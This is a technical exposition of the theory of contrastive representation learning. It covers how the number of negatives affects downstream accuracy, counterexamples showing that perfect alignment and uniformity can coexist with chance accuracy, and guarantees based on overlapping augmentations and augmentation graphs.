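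The harm arises because minimizing the contrastive loss can select the wrong encoder. One encoder might separate the classes but leave some spread within each, so that collisions add a lot to its loss. A collapsed encoder has no spread, and Arora and colleagues give an example in which it has the lower loss. Their example uses vectors of unrestricted length, so it does not carry over directly to the unit sphere.

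A worsening upper bound does not mean accuracy falls. Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-100 and on Wiki-3029, a set of sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles in which each article is a class. Adding negatives helped at first and then stopped helping.

### Enough negatives to cover every class

Nozawa and Sato (2021), in *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning*, point out that using few negatives also has a drawback. A classifier has to choose among all C classes, and the contrastive task resembles that choice only if its candidates include every class. On average, it takes C(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/C) random draws to see every class (the coupon collector's problem), which is about 29 draws for 10 classes, 519 for 100 and 7,500 for 1,000.

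Nozawa and Sato assume that positive pairs are two augmentations of one image, as in SimCLR, and that augmentation does not change the class. Let v be the chance that the anchor and its M negatives together cover all the classes. Their bound is

$$\mathcal{L}\geq\tfrac12\Big[v\,\mathcal{L}_{\sup}+(1-v)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sub}}+\mathbb{E}\log(\mathrm{Col}+1)\Big]+d$$

When some classes are missing, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the classification loss over the classes that do appear. Col is the number of collisions. The term d corrects for the fact that an image resembles its own augmented copy more than it resembles its class mean. As M grows, v approaches 1, so the contrastive loss comes to contain the full classification loss.

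The bound is a weak guarantee. If we rearrange it and insert the losses that Nozawa and Sato measured on CIFAR-10, we get a ceiling on $\mathcal{L}_{\sup}$ of about 6.4 with 128 candidates and 7.7 with 512. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only log 10 ≈ 2.3. The ceiling rises because it contains twice the contrastive loss, which grows like log M, and subtracts the collision term only once.

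The accuracies of their SimCLR encoders did rise with the number of candidates, M + 1. The table shows linear accuracy, in per cent, on the projection head's output and on the layer before the head:

| Candidates | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, before head | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, before head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 77.13 | 82.02 | – | – |
| 128 | 81.33 | 85.43 | 41.95 | 57.92 |
| 256 | 82.85 | 86.68 | 43.53 | 58.91 |
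| 512 | 84.13 | 87.66 | 45.16 | 59.30 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 46.57 | 59.46 |

Class coverage does not explain the pattern well. On CIFAR-10, 128 candidates almost always include all ten classes, yet going from 128 to 512 still adds 2.8 points on the output. On CIFAR-100, 256 candidates almost never include all 100 classes and 1,024 almost always do, but accuracy does not jump between those sizes.

Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, combine coverage and collisions in one coefficient. They keep the hidden classes and independent positives of Arora and colleagues, but fix the downstream task as a choice among all C classes. For equally common classes, they prove that

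$$\mathcal{L}_{\sup}\leq\frac{4(C-1)H_{C-1}}{M\,(1-q_M)}\,\big(\mathcal{L}-q_M\big),\qquad H_{C-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{C-1}$$

The M in the denominator reflects better coverage, and the factor $1-q_M$ reflects collisions. The coefficient is smallest when M is just below the number of classes. With ten classes, the coefficient is 113 at M = 1, 29 at M = 10 and more than 10¹¹ at M = 256.

Ash and colleagues found a much weaker version of this trade-off on Wiki-3029. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives, peaked, and then declined slowly. The best M increased slowly with the number of classes. When they excluded negatives from the anchor's class, accuracy rose by 1.5% with 200 classes and 1,000 negatives, and most of the decline at large M disappeared. Collisions therefore reduced accuracy, but by far less than the coefficient would allow. They suggest that their results may call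 into question using the infinite-negatives limit to explain downstream accuracy at all.

False negatives can also come from noisy labels. For instance, a user of a recommender system may have been interested in an article without clicking on it. *Rethinking InfoNCE* found that the best number of negatives was about 4 for recommending news, 20 for recommending films and 180 for matching news headlines with articles. The labels were least reliable in the first task and most reliable in the last. A training example is misleading if any negative is really a better match than the positive, and each extra negative makes that more likely.

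### When collisions do no harm

Upper bounds hold for every encoder, including bad ones that training would never choose. Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt In Contrastive Learning?*, instead ask which encoder on the unit sphere has the lowest expected loss. They still draw positives independently from the same class, and they also assume that classes are equally common and do not overlap. Under these assumptions, the best encoder at every M maps each class to a single point, and the C points form the corners of a regular simplex. Its classification loss does not depend on M, so collisions do not increase it.

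The proof first shows that spread within a class does not help reduce the contrastive loss. Moving the whole class to the embedding of a randomly chosen member does not raise the loss on average. The rest of the proof follows the single-batch argument, with the C class points in place of the N embeddings.

This result is consistent with the limit theorem, in which the uniform distribution minimises the second term, because the positive pairs are different. Here the partner of a cat can be any other cat, so perfect alignment forces all the cats to one point, and no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and uniform. Suppose cats fill one half of the circle evenly and dogs fill the other half. The embeddings are uniform, but two random cats have a mean similarity of only 0.41, and the limiting loss at τ = 0.5 is 0.013. Putting all the cats at one point and all the dogs at the opposite point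 lowers the loss to −0.675. When positive pairs were coinciding augmentations of one image, the uniform arrangement had the lower loss.

Awasthi and colleagues also trained encoders on CIFAR images with positive pairs from the same class and no augmentation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steadily from M = 1 to M = 512. On CIFAR-100, the class means spread out as predicted, with an average cosine similarity of 0.003, close to the −0.01 of a simplex. But the classes did not shrink to points, and a typical embedding was still about 42° from its class mean.

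For classes of unequal size, Awasthi and colleagues conjecture that more negatives never increase the classification loss of the best encoder. They computed that loss numerically for 28 sets of class sizes, and it fell at every step in 22 of them. They attribute the exceptions to numerical error, but the conjecture is unproven. Even for classes of equal size, the theorem describes the exact minimum with unlimited data, which training may not reach and a network may be unable to represent. Awasthi and colleagues also note that the declines in earlier experiments were only one or two points and could be noise.

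### Negatives as samples of class centres

Coverage arguments only need each class to appear at least once among the negatives, so they make no use of further negatives. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows how every negative can contribute. The mean classifier's loss contains an average of exponentials over all C class centres. A random negative is a noisy version of a randomly chosen centre, so the average over M negatives is a Monte Carlo (random-sample) estimate of the classifier's average. That average includes the anchor's own class, so removing collisions (negatives from the anchor's class) would bias the estimate.

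Zhang and colleagues assume independent positives and equally common classes, set τ = 1 and leave the positive out of the denominator. They subtract log M from the contrastive loss and log C from the classification loss, which puts the two on the same scale. With bars for the adjusted losses and V for the variance of embeddings within a class, their result is

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}-\frac V2-\frac{e}{\sqrt M}\;\leq\;\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\sup}\;\leq\;\bar{\mathcal{L}}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}$$

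For the upper bound, Jensen's inequality shows that replacing each negative with its class centre cannot raise the loss. The remaining error, from using M random centres instead of all C, is at most e/√M. This limit is 0.86 at M = 10, 0.17 at M = 256 and 0.01 at M = 65,536. An earlier bound by Bao and colleagues has an error of 0.87 at every M.

With infinitely many negatives, the error term in the upper bound vanishes, and a low contrastive loss guarantees a low classification loss. The lower bound still contains V/2, which is at most 0.5 for vectors of length 1. This result is the best theoretical support for the claim that more negatives help, but it depends heavily on the independence assumption. Crops violate that assumption, because two crops of one dog photograph resemble each other far more than two random dog photographs do. Without independence, the upper bound gains a term $2\sqrt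 V$ that adding negatives cannot reduce, and Zhang and colleagues use overlapping augmentations to control it.

Zhang and colleagues also computed the competing bounds for a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10. As M grew, the bounds of Arora and colleagues and of Ash and colleagues grew sharply, while the bound of Zhang and colleagues became tighter. SimCLR's positives violate the independence assumption, so this experiment compares the sizes of the bounds but does not test the theorem.

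The method SwAV compares images with learned cluster centres instead of individual negatives. Nozawa and Sato note that it kept its ImageNet accuracy when the batch shrank from 4,096 images to 200, whereas SimCLR did not. This indirectly supports the idea that negatives matter as estimates of centres, although SwAV also differs from SimCLR in other ways.

### Learning from finite data

An encoder can also fit its n training examples better than it fits new data. Arora and colleagues' bound on this generalisation error grows with M. In *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023), Lei and colleagues improved the bound by a factor of M, up to logarithms, leaving a logarithmic dependence on M. This is their sharpest result for a broad class of losses. It uses the fact that if no similarity difference between a negative and the positive changes by more than δ, InfoNCE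 changes by at most δ, however many negatives there are.

The argument tracks only the negative that changes most, so it ignores the averaging inside the loss. Whiteley, in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, keeps the average. If switching from one encoder to another moves the embedding of negative i by a distance $\delta_i$, the negatives' contribution to the change in the loss is at most

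$$\frac{3}{\tau}\,e^{2/(\beta\tau)}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\delta_i^{\,\beta}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

for any β ≥ 1. A larger β shrinks the exponential factor but gives more weight to the largest movements. Whiteley chooses β = 2/τ, which turns the exponential factor into e. M enters the resulting bound on the generalisation error only through an average over the negatives, which is why that bound does not grow with M for inputs of a given size.

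Averaging helps much less at low temperatures. Suppose one of 65,536 negatives moves by 1 and the others stay still. The expression in brackets, raised to the power 1/β, is 0.06 at τ = 0.5 but 0.68 at τ = 0.07. At the lower temperature, a single negative counts almost as much as it would in a maximum.

Whiteley's result removes a reason to expect harm from many negatives, but it does not show that they help. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, obtain a bound that does fall with M, because they compare the training loss with the limiting loss instead of the expected loss at M negatives. If each anchor has its own negatives, the difference is of order

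$$\frac1M+\frac1{\sqrt n}$$

where n is the number of anchors. If all anchors share the same negatives, the first term becomes $1/\sqrt M$. The first term is the error from replacing infinitely many negatives with M, so its decline is another form of the convergence in the limit theorem. Once M is much larger than √n, the second term dominates the first formula and further negatives add little. For ImageNet, √n is about 1,130, but the hidden constants are too large for this to be a practical threshold. For similarities between −1 and 1 at τ = 0.5, the bound on the first term is about 9 million divided by M.

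Li and colleagues also prove that a low limiting loss leads to good retrieval, measured by the chance that a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one. An item is relevant if it is drawn from the distribution of positive partners. If the limiting loss exceeds its minimum over all scoring functions by ε, this chance is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best possible value. For example, an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees a chance within 0.2 of the best. For augmented photographs, the guarantee applies to finding another view of the same photograph. If that photograph shows a dog, this need not help a classifier find other dogs.

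### What a larger batch changes

In SimCLR, a larger batch also means more negatives, so it changes both the loss and the training process. The ideal embeddings may stay almost the same, as they did on the circle, but the loss penalizes imperfect embeddings differently.

More negatives help partly because a larger sample contains harder ones. If embeddings are uniform in 128 dimensions, the nearest of 256 negatives has a similarity to the anchor of about 0.25, and the nearest of 16,382 about 0.34. Wang and Liu's experiments suggest that such close negatives provide most of the benefit, though they are also the most likely to share the anchor's class.

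A larger batch also averages the gradient over more anchors, which makes it less noisy even if M stays fixed. If M grows too, the gradient becomes a less biased estimate of the limiting loss's gradient.

Most comparisons cannot separate these effects. Nozawa and Sato, for example, raised the learning rate in proportion to M + 1, so the gains in their table could come partly from the higher learning rate. Ash and colleagues separated the effects by drawing M negatives at random from the candidates in a batch. On Wiki-3029, a larger batch could improve accuracy even at the same M, so some of the benefit of large batches on that dataset did not come from the number of negatives. The best results came from the largest batch with an intermediate M.

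Their results on images depended on the kind of positive pair. With augmented copies as positives, accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10 tended to rise with both batch size and M. With positives from the same class and no augmentation, accuracy on SVHN barely depended on either. On CIFAR-10 it tended to rise as the batch got smaller, which Ash and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect of noisy gradients. Awasthi and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady gain with the same kind of positives. Ash and colleagues conjecture that the usual benefit of more negatives may come from augmentations tuned for vision rather than the contrastive loss itself.

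A method can use many negatives without a large batch, as MoCo does with its queue. With kernel losses, the batch size does not affect the expected loss. SogCLR, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is designed to contrast each anchor with all the negatives in the dataset while processing only a small batch at each step. According to Li and colleagues, it performed better than SimCLR.

Li and colleagues tested their theory by training CLIP models with different numbers of anchors and negatives. They measured zero-shot classification on ImageNet and retrieval on two collections of captioned photographs, and they report that the results support the predicted trade-off between M and n. M is the size of their whole pool of negatives, so we cannot tell how large a batch has to be from the M at which performance levels off.

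## Perfect alignment and uniformity with chance accuracy

The main objection to Wang and Isola's account is that an encoder can be perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, and so minimise the limiting loss, yet still be useless for classification.

The alignment loss depends only on the distances within positive pairs, and the uniformity loss only on how the embeddings are spread over the sphere. If each augmented image could have come from only one original, we can swap the embeddings of a cat image and a dog image, moving all the augmentations of each together, without changing either loss. Positive pairs stay as close as before, and the embeddings occupy the same points. But the swap can change the accuracy of a linear probe, which depends on whether cats are embedded near other cats.

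The argument assumes that different images have no augmentations in common. If cropping could reduce photos of two cats to the same patch of fur, perfect alignment would require both photos to map to the same point, and moving only one of them would separate a positive pair. The argument does not address how often real augmentations overlap in this way.

### Four images at the corners of a square

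Suppose a dataset has two cats and two dogs, and an encoder on the circle puts each image, with all its augmentations, at its own corner of a square. The table compares two orders around the circle:

| Order | Alignment loss | Uniformity loss (t = 1) | Distance between class means | Most images a line can classify correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, cat, dog, dog | 0 | −1.132 | 1.41 | 4 of 4 |
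| Cat, dog, cat, dog | 0 | −1.132 | 0 | 3 of 4 |

In the second row, each class occupies two opposite corners, so no straight line separates the two cats from the two dogs.

With so few images, a random placement is usually linearly separable. A line can separate the classes in four of the six ways to assign two cats and two dogs to the corners. Separable placements quickly become rarer as the dataset grows. If ten cats and ten dogs are evenly spaced around the circle, a line can separate them only when the cats occupy ten consecutive positions, which happens in 20 of the 184,756 possible assignments.

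Alignment and uniformity do not measure the distance between class means. Suppose a classifier ignores the embedding and gives each class a probability equal to its frequency. The gradient of the cross-entropy at this classifier depends only on how far each class mean is from the overall mean. If all the class means coincide, the gradient is zero, and because the cross-entropy is convex, no linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy. Perfect uniformity puts the overall mean at the centre of the sphere but does not restrict the individual class means.

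A linear classifier can fit more labellings in higher dimensions. In 128 dimensions, it can fit any labelling of 129 points in general position, so it could fit a dataset that small even if the encoder had scrambled it. Its accuracy on new images would still be at chance if the encoder had scrambled those too.

### Random places for any number of classes

*Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned the objection into a formal counterexample, which Zhang and colleagues later restated. It has N training images from K classes, with augmentations so weak that no two images share a view. The encoder maps all views of an image to one point and distributes the N points at random over the sphere, as evenly as possible. Wang and colleagues conclude that this encoder minimizes InfoNCE, but that its downstream accuracy is at most 1/K + ε, where ε is close to zero for large N.

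The proof uses the law of large numbers. In any fixed region of the sphere, a large random sample contains nearly equal numbers of images from each class. A classifier that assigns the whole region to one class is therefore right for about 1/K of the images there.

This step assumes that the encoder places images independently of their class, which uniformity alone does not guarantee. Cats could fill one half of the sphere evenly and dogs the other, and a plane would then separate them perfectly. The region must also be chosen without using the labels, because a sufficiently flexible classifier could memorise the N points. The result therefore applies to classifiers of limited complexity, such as linear ones, which can still perform at chance when alignment and uniformity are perfect.

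A bound from the same paper shows how large the effect is. For τ = 1 and infinitely many negatives, Wang and colleagues proved that

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\sup}\leq\bar{\mathcal{L}}+\sqrt{V}$$

V is again the variance within a class, and the bars mark the adjusted losses, so a classifier that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 0. In the counterexample, the class means are all at the centre of the sphere, so V is 1 and the mean classifier has chance accuracy. In 128 dimensions, the adjusted contrastive loss is −0.996, so the upper bound on the classification loss is 0.004. The true value is 0. The variance term cancels almost all the benefit of the low contrastive loss, but in this example it could be at most 0.004 smaller without making the bound false.

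Zhang and colleagues point out that the counterexample cannot arise if positive pairs are drawn independently from the same class, because alignment then pulls the embeddings of each class together.

### Almost every rearrangement fails

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved a more general result that does not require the starting encoder to be uniform, or even good. They assume N equally likely inputs, two classes of equal size, and augmentations that never overlap between inputs. The embedding dimension m must be small compared with N/log N. For any encoder, there is then another with the same or lower contrastive loss whose best linear classifier has an error of at least

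$$\frac12-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m\log N}{N}}\right)$$

Lemma 4.1 covers embeddings of any length. Lemma 4.2 covers embeddings restricted to a given set, such as the unit sphere, and adds a condition on the augmentations. The augmentation program must draw a random recipe w, such as a particular crop and colour shift, independently of the image, and different recipes must give different results on the same image. Saunshi and colleagues argue that many practical pipelines use a common source of randomness like this.

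For embeddings of any length, the proof first replaces the embeddings of each input's augmentations with their average. The loss is convex in the similarities, so averaging cannot increase it. Each input now has a single vector. Permuting these vectors among the inputs leaves the loss unchanged because every pair of inputs is equally likely.

The average of several unit vectors is usually shorter than 1, so averaging embeddings would usually take them off the unit sphere. The proof of Lemma 4.2 therefore permutes whole sets of embeddings instead. If the permutation sends image i to image π(i), the new encoder maps image i, augmented with recipe w, to the embedding that the old encoder gave image π(i) augmented with the same recipe. Such an encoder exists because the augmentations don't overlap, so each augmented picture comes from only one original and one recipe.

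The last step counts labellings. Permuting the vectors is equivalent to permuting the labels, and N inputs have $\binom{N}{N/2}$ balanced labellings, which is nearly $2^N$. A linear classifier in m dimensions can produce at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{N}{i}$$

labellings of N fixed points. When m is much smaller than N, this number is so small that even the labellings that come close to one of them make up only a small part of the total. Some permutation must therefore produce labels that every linear classifier gets wrong nearly half the time.

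The constants in the proof imply that, for 50,000 inputs in 128 dimensions, some rearrangement has an error of at least 38.2%. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, divided into two equal groups, the lower bound is 47.3%. The same count shows that, in the ImageNet case, fewer than one rearrangement in $10^{10000}$ would let any linear classifier get 60% of the images right. If training picked at random among rearrangements with equal loss, it would essentially never find a useful one.

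### Why no bound on the loss alone can help

Saunshi and colleagues draw a corollary about guarantees of downstream accuracy. Suppose a theorem bounds the classification error using only the data distribution, the augmentations, the labels, the form of the contrastive loss, its value and the embedding dimension, and that the bound never gets smaller as the loss rises. If the augmentations don't overlap, the bound must be close to 1/2 for every encoder, including perfect ones. This is because a good encoder has a scrambled counterpart with the same or lower loss and an error near 1/2. The bound must hold for the scrambled encoder, and it can't be lower for the good one, whose loss is at least as high.

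More unlabelled data would not fix this failure, because the corollary concerns the expected loss and the failure therefore does not come from overfitting. The guaranteed error also moves closer to 1/2 as N grows.

A different measure of spread would not help either. The permutation in Lemma 4.2 preserves the whole distributions of embeddings and of positive pairs, so it leaves InfoNCE unchanged at every temperature and every number of negatives. It also leaves the Wasserstein measure, the tree length and the intrinsic dimension unchanged. Where such measures predict accuracy among published models, they do so because of the kinds of encoders that training tends to produce.

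A guarantee can avoid the corollary if it depends on something that the permutation changes, such as the within-class variance V, or if it covers only a restricted set of encoders. It can also avoid the corollary by assuming that augmentations overlap, as the bounds for independent draws from one class do.

### An encoder that keeps colour and drops shape

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021), published a year before the paper by Saunshi and colleagues, proves a related result in the limit of infinitely many negatives. It assumes that several independent features, such as colour and shape, determine each input, that each feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere, and that augmentations of different inputs never coincide. An encoder "suppresses" a feature if the distribution of embeddings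 is the same whatever the feature's value, and "distinguishes" it if different values produce embeddings in separate regions. Proposition 1 states that, for each feature, at least one encoder that suppresses it and at least one that distinguishes it minimise the limiting loss.

Suppose each image has two features, colour and shape, that are both uniformly distributed. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives all augmentations of an image the same embedding, because the original image, and therefore its colour, can be identified from any of them. Its embeddings are uniform because colour is uniform. An encoder that outputs only the shape is perfectly aligned and uniform for the same reasons. A probe for shape does no better than guessing on the colour encoder but can do well on the shape encoder.

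A scrambled encoder still maps each image to its own point, so the embedding contains the image's class information, but a linear classifier cannot extract it. The colour encoder discards shape, so no classifier can recover shape from its embedding. Perfect uniformity therefore does not guarantee that the embedding preserves any particular piece of information, even one that augmentation leaves unchanged.

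Saunshi and colleagues' lemmas are more general because they hold for any number of negatives and do not assume uniform features. Robinson and colleagues' assumptions are closer to a common practical problem, in which an encoder solves the contrastive task with an easy feature without learning a harder one.

Robinson and colleagues looked for this problem in 33 SimCLR encoders, which they trained with different settings on the Trifeature dataset. Each image in the dataset has one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. They also trained seven encoders on photographs of objects with copies of a handwritten digit pasted on top. Those with a lower loss tended to recognise the digit better and the object worse. Seven encoders are too few for a reliable correlation, but the Trifeature result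 shows that the loss can rank encoders correctly for one task and wrongly for another on the same images.

At high temperatures the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly, and at low temperatures they did the opposite. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a second proposition. If the anchor, its partner and all the negatives share a feature, every minimiser of the limiting loss suppresses that feature, because the embeddings must then be uniform separately for each value of the feature, so their distribution does not depend on it. A low temperature concentrates the loss on negatives that resemble the anchor in the features the encoder already uses, which pushes the encoder towards other features at the expense of the original ones.

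To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It adds a second InfoNCE loss that lowers the positive's similarity by ε and raises every negative's by ε. On Trifeature, with ε = 0.1, it improved the probe for all three features at each of three temperatures. On ImageNet-100, it raised the accuracy of an improved version of MoCo from 80.4% to 81.1% at its best setting.

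The method shifts the similarities, which multiplies the negatives' total weight relative to the positive by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$. For ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.5 at τ = 0.5 and 55 at τ = 0.05. In the infinite-negatives limit, the shift only adds the constant 2ε/τ to the loss, so the bad minimisers, including the encoder that drops shape, are still optimal. The improvement must therefore come from training with finitely many negatives, where the extra weight strengthens the gradient for anchors that the encoder already matches well.

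### Equal loss, 50 points apart

Saunshi and colleagues also tested the objection on artificial data where they could construct good and bad minimisers. An input is a list of 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a linear function of the first ten determines its class. An augmentation multiplies the other 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1. This preserves the class, as a good augmentation should, but it also preserves every sign, so the original can be recovered exactly from any augmented list and no two inputs share an augmentation.

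| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained, two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Trained, two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained, linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Both constructed encoders are global minimisers of the loss, but one has perfect classification accuracy and the other has chance accuracy. Among the trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss and by far the best accuracy. A linear encoder cannot compute signs, so it cannot identify an input from its augmentations the way the spurious encoder does.

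The two-layer networks are more informative for practice because they share an architecture and their losses differ by only 0.001. Adding weight decay raised accuracy by 15 points. The 95% confidence intervals over ten runs are about 5 points either way, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Saunshi and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay by its downstream accuracy, which somewhat favours the network trained with it. Even so, one could not have told from the loss that one setting was much better than the other.

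The data are artificial, so Saunshi and colleagues also looked for a bad encoder on real images with SimCLR's full set of augmentations. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one change, subtracting from each embedding the mean embedding of its class before computing the loss. The resulting encoder had a low contrastive loss but poor linear accuracy.

This happens because subtraction moves the class means to the same point, which leaves a linear classifier with almost nothing to separate the classes by. The loss can still be low because images within a class remain distinguishable.

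This experiment shows that embeddings with a low loss and little linear class information exist for real images and standard augmentations, but not that ordinary training might find them. The subtraction uses the labels, so the encoder combines a ResNet with knowledge of each image's class. Saunshi and colleagues note that the calculation assumes images from different classes never share an augmentation.

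Saunshi and colleagues observed something similar in text without interference. They trained encoders on news articles from four topics, using two-dimensional embeddings and augmentations that drop 30% of the words. A recurrent network spread each topic around the circle and put the augmentations of an article close together, which they compare to alignment and uniformity, but the topics were not linearly separable. A simpler encoder that averages word vectors aligned its pairs less well, but placed the topics in roughly different quarters of the circle. Two dimensions leave little room for four topics, so this is more an illustration than a test of practical encoders.

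### Which claims survive

In their defence, Wang and Isola claimed a correlation and a causal effect. They called both alignment and uniformity "necessary for a good representation", but never claimed that the two are sufficient. A scrambled encoder that nobody would obtain by training does not refute a pattern among 523 trained encoders.

They also identified part of the gap. Their discussion leaves for future work a formal version of the intuition that connected sets with smooth boundaries are nearly linearly separable on the sphere. If each class occupied such a set, alignment and uniformity might be almost enough to explain accuracy. Scrambling breaks this condition by scattering each class in isolated points. The condition would also need strengthening, because connected sets can interlock. The two pieces of felt on a tennis ball are each connected and have a smooth boundary, but no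 plane separates them.

The theorem about the limit still holds, and Robinson and colleagues rely on the same limit for their result. The correlation still holds for the encoders, augmentations and tasks that Wang and Isola tested. It need not hold for others, since on Trifeature a lower loss went with worse recognition of shape, and on the artificial data two networks with almost the same loss differed by 15 points.

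Alignment and uniformity are necessary for high accuracy only in a weak sense. Complete collapse ruins an encoder, but the linear encoder achieves high accuracy without a loss near the minimum. The fine-tuning experiment is still evidence that changing the two properties can change accuracy, but they cannot be the only cause, because swapping images changes accuracy while both stay fixed.

Preserved information does not fully explain why the embeddings are useful. A scrambled encoder preserves the identity of every image, yet a probe on its embeddings has only chance accuracy. If trained encoders place cats near other cats, the reason must be something that the swap ignores, such as overlap between augmentations or the inductive bias of the network and its training algorithm.

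## Overlapping augmentations and the encoder's inductive bias

Swapping the embeddings of a cat image and a dog image leaves the loss unchanged if neither image shares an augmented view with any other image and the encoder can be any function. Both conditions may fail in practice. If augmentations of different images overlap, a swap pulls positive pairs apart and raises the loss. And gradient descent on a real network may never produce an encoder with such swaps, even if that encoder's loss would be as low as a good encoder's.

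### Two cars that share a wheel

SimCLR's crops are so severe that views of different images can overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that two different cars become very hard to tell apart when both are cropped to a wheel. If one picture is a possible view of both cars, perfect alignment gives it the same embedding as every other view of either car. Both cars then have the same embedding, even though no positive pair contained both whole cars.

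A small example has two cars, A and B, and two pens, C and D. Half the views of each car show a wheel, w, that looks the same on both cars, and the other half show the whole car, a or b. Half the views of each pen show a nib, n, that looks the same on both pens, and the other half show the whole pen, c or d. Perfect alignment maps all the car views to one point and all the pen views to one point. On the circle at τ = 0.5, the limiting loss is −0.675 if these two points are opposite.

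Swapping the embeddings of b and d puts car B's whole view among the pens. The embeddings still cover the same two points in the same proportions, so the second term of the limit does not change. But b and w form a positive pair and are now at opposite points, so the alignment loss rises from 0 to 1 and the limiting loss rises to 0.325.

InfoNCE does not require the cars to coincide. Moving a and b 45° to either side of w, and c and d 45° to either side of n, lowers the limiting loss to −0.751. The cars then spread over one half of the circle and the pens over the other, and a straight line still separates the cars from the pens.

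### The augmentation graph and its eigenvalues

In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a theorem about a graph. Every possible view is a vertex, and the weight of the edge between two views is the probability of drawing them as a positive pair. In the example, edges join a to w and w to b, but no edge joins a to b, because no single photograph produces both. The graph has two separate pieces, the cars and the pens.

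Their graph covers the whole population of images, including those nobody collected. Two images of French bulldogs may look very different, but a long chain of other bulldog images can connect them, each similar to the next.

They also replaced InfoNCE with a loss that is easier to analyse, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spec}}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x)^{\top}f(x^-)\big)^2\right]$$

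As in the limit of InfoNCE, one term attracts positive pairs and the other repels random pairs. The embeddings here can have any length. Write $w_{xy}$ for the weight of an edge and $w_x$ for the probability of the view x. Up to a constant, the loss equals

$$\sum_{x,y}\left(\frac{w_{xy}}{\sqrt{w_xw_y}}-\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)^{\top}\sqrt{w_y}\,f(y)\right)^2$$

The fractions form a matrix that depends only on the data and the augmentations. Minimising the loss means finding the m-dimensional embeddings that best approximate this matrix, and the matrix's m leading eigenvectors provide them. Training therefore does the same thing as spectral clustering, an older method that uses eigenvectors to split a graph into parts with few edges between them.

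In the example, the matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. With m = 2, the best encoder uses the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, which distinguish cars from pens and nothing else. If the wheels and nibs looked different on each object, the graph would have four pieces and the eigenvalue 1 would occur four times. The encoder could then use any two combinations of the four eigenvectors, including one that groups car A with pen C and car B with pen D.

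The general guarantee uses $\lambda_i$, which is 1 minus the i-th largest eigenvalue. In the form that Saunshi and colleagues give, the error of the best linear classifier is, up to constants, at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_{m'+1}}+\frac{m'\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spec}}(f)-\min\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spec}}\big)}{(\lambda_{m+1}-\lambda_{m'})^2}$$

for any m′ up to m. Here α is the lowest possible error in predicting an image's class from one view, so it is small when views of different classes rarely coincide. A large $\lambda_{m'+1}$ means that nobody could cut the graph into m′ + 1 pieces without cutting many edges. The error is low if classes are nearly disconnected from each other but well connected inside. A class can also consist of several pieces, such as breeds of dog, as long as m exceeds the total number of pieces.

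HaoChen and colleagues describe the same condition using a random walk that starts at a view and moves at each step to a randomly drawn partner of the current view. The walk's position should stop depending on where in the class it started long before the walk reaches another class. The earlier assumption that positives are independent draws from one class requires this to happen after a single step.

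### Chains between images

Zhang and colleagues prove a related guarantee for InfoNCE itself. In their graph, the vertices are whole images, and two images are joined by an edge if they share at least one view. They assume that each class is connected and that the two members of every positive pair are at most ε apart.

If a chain of at most D positive pairs links any two views of a class, the triangle inequality puts those views at most Dε apart. In the example, D is 2, because the chain from a to b goes through w. (Zhang and colleagues count steps between images, which can give one fewer.) This limits the variance within a class, the term that scrambling had made large. With the losses adjusted as in their earlier bounds and τ = 1, they get

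$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\sup}\leq\bar{\mathcal{L}}+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}$$

where α is now the chance that the members of a positive pair belong to different classes. With perfect alignment, no label errors and infinitely many negatives, the extra terms vanish. They prove a matching lower bound, so in that ideal case the contrastive loss and the classification loss are equal.

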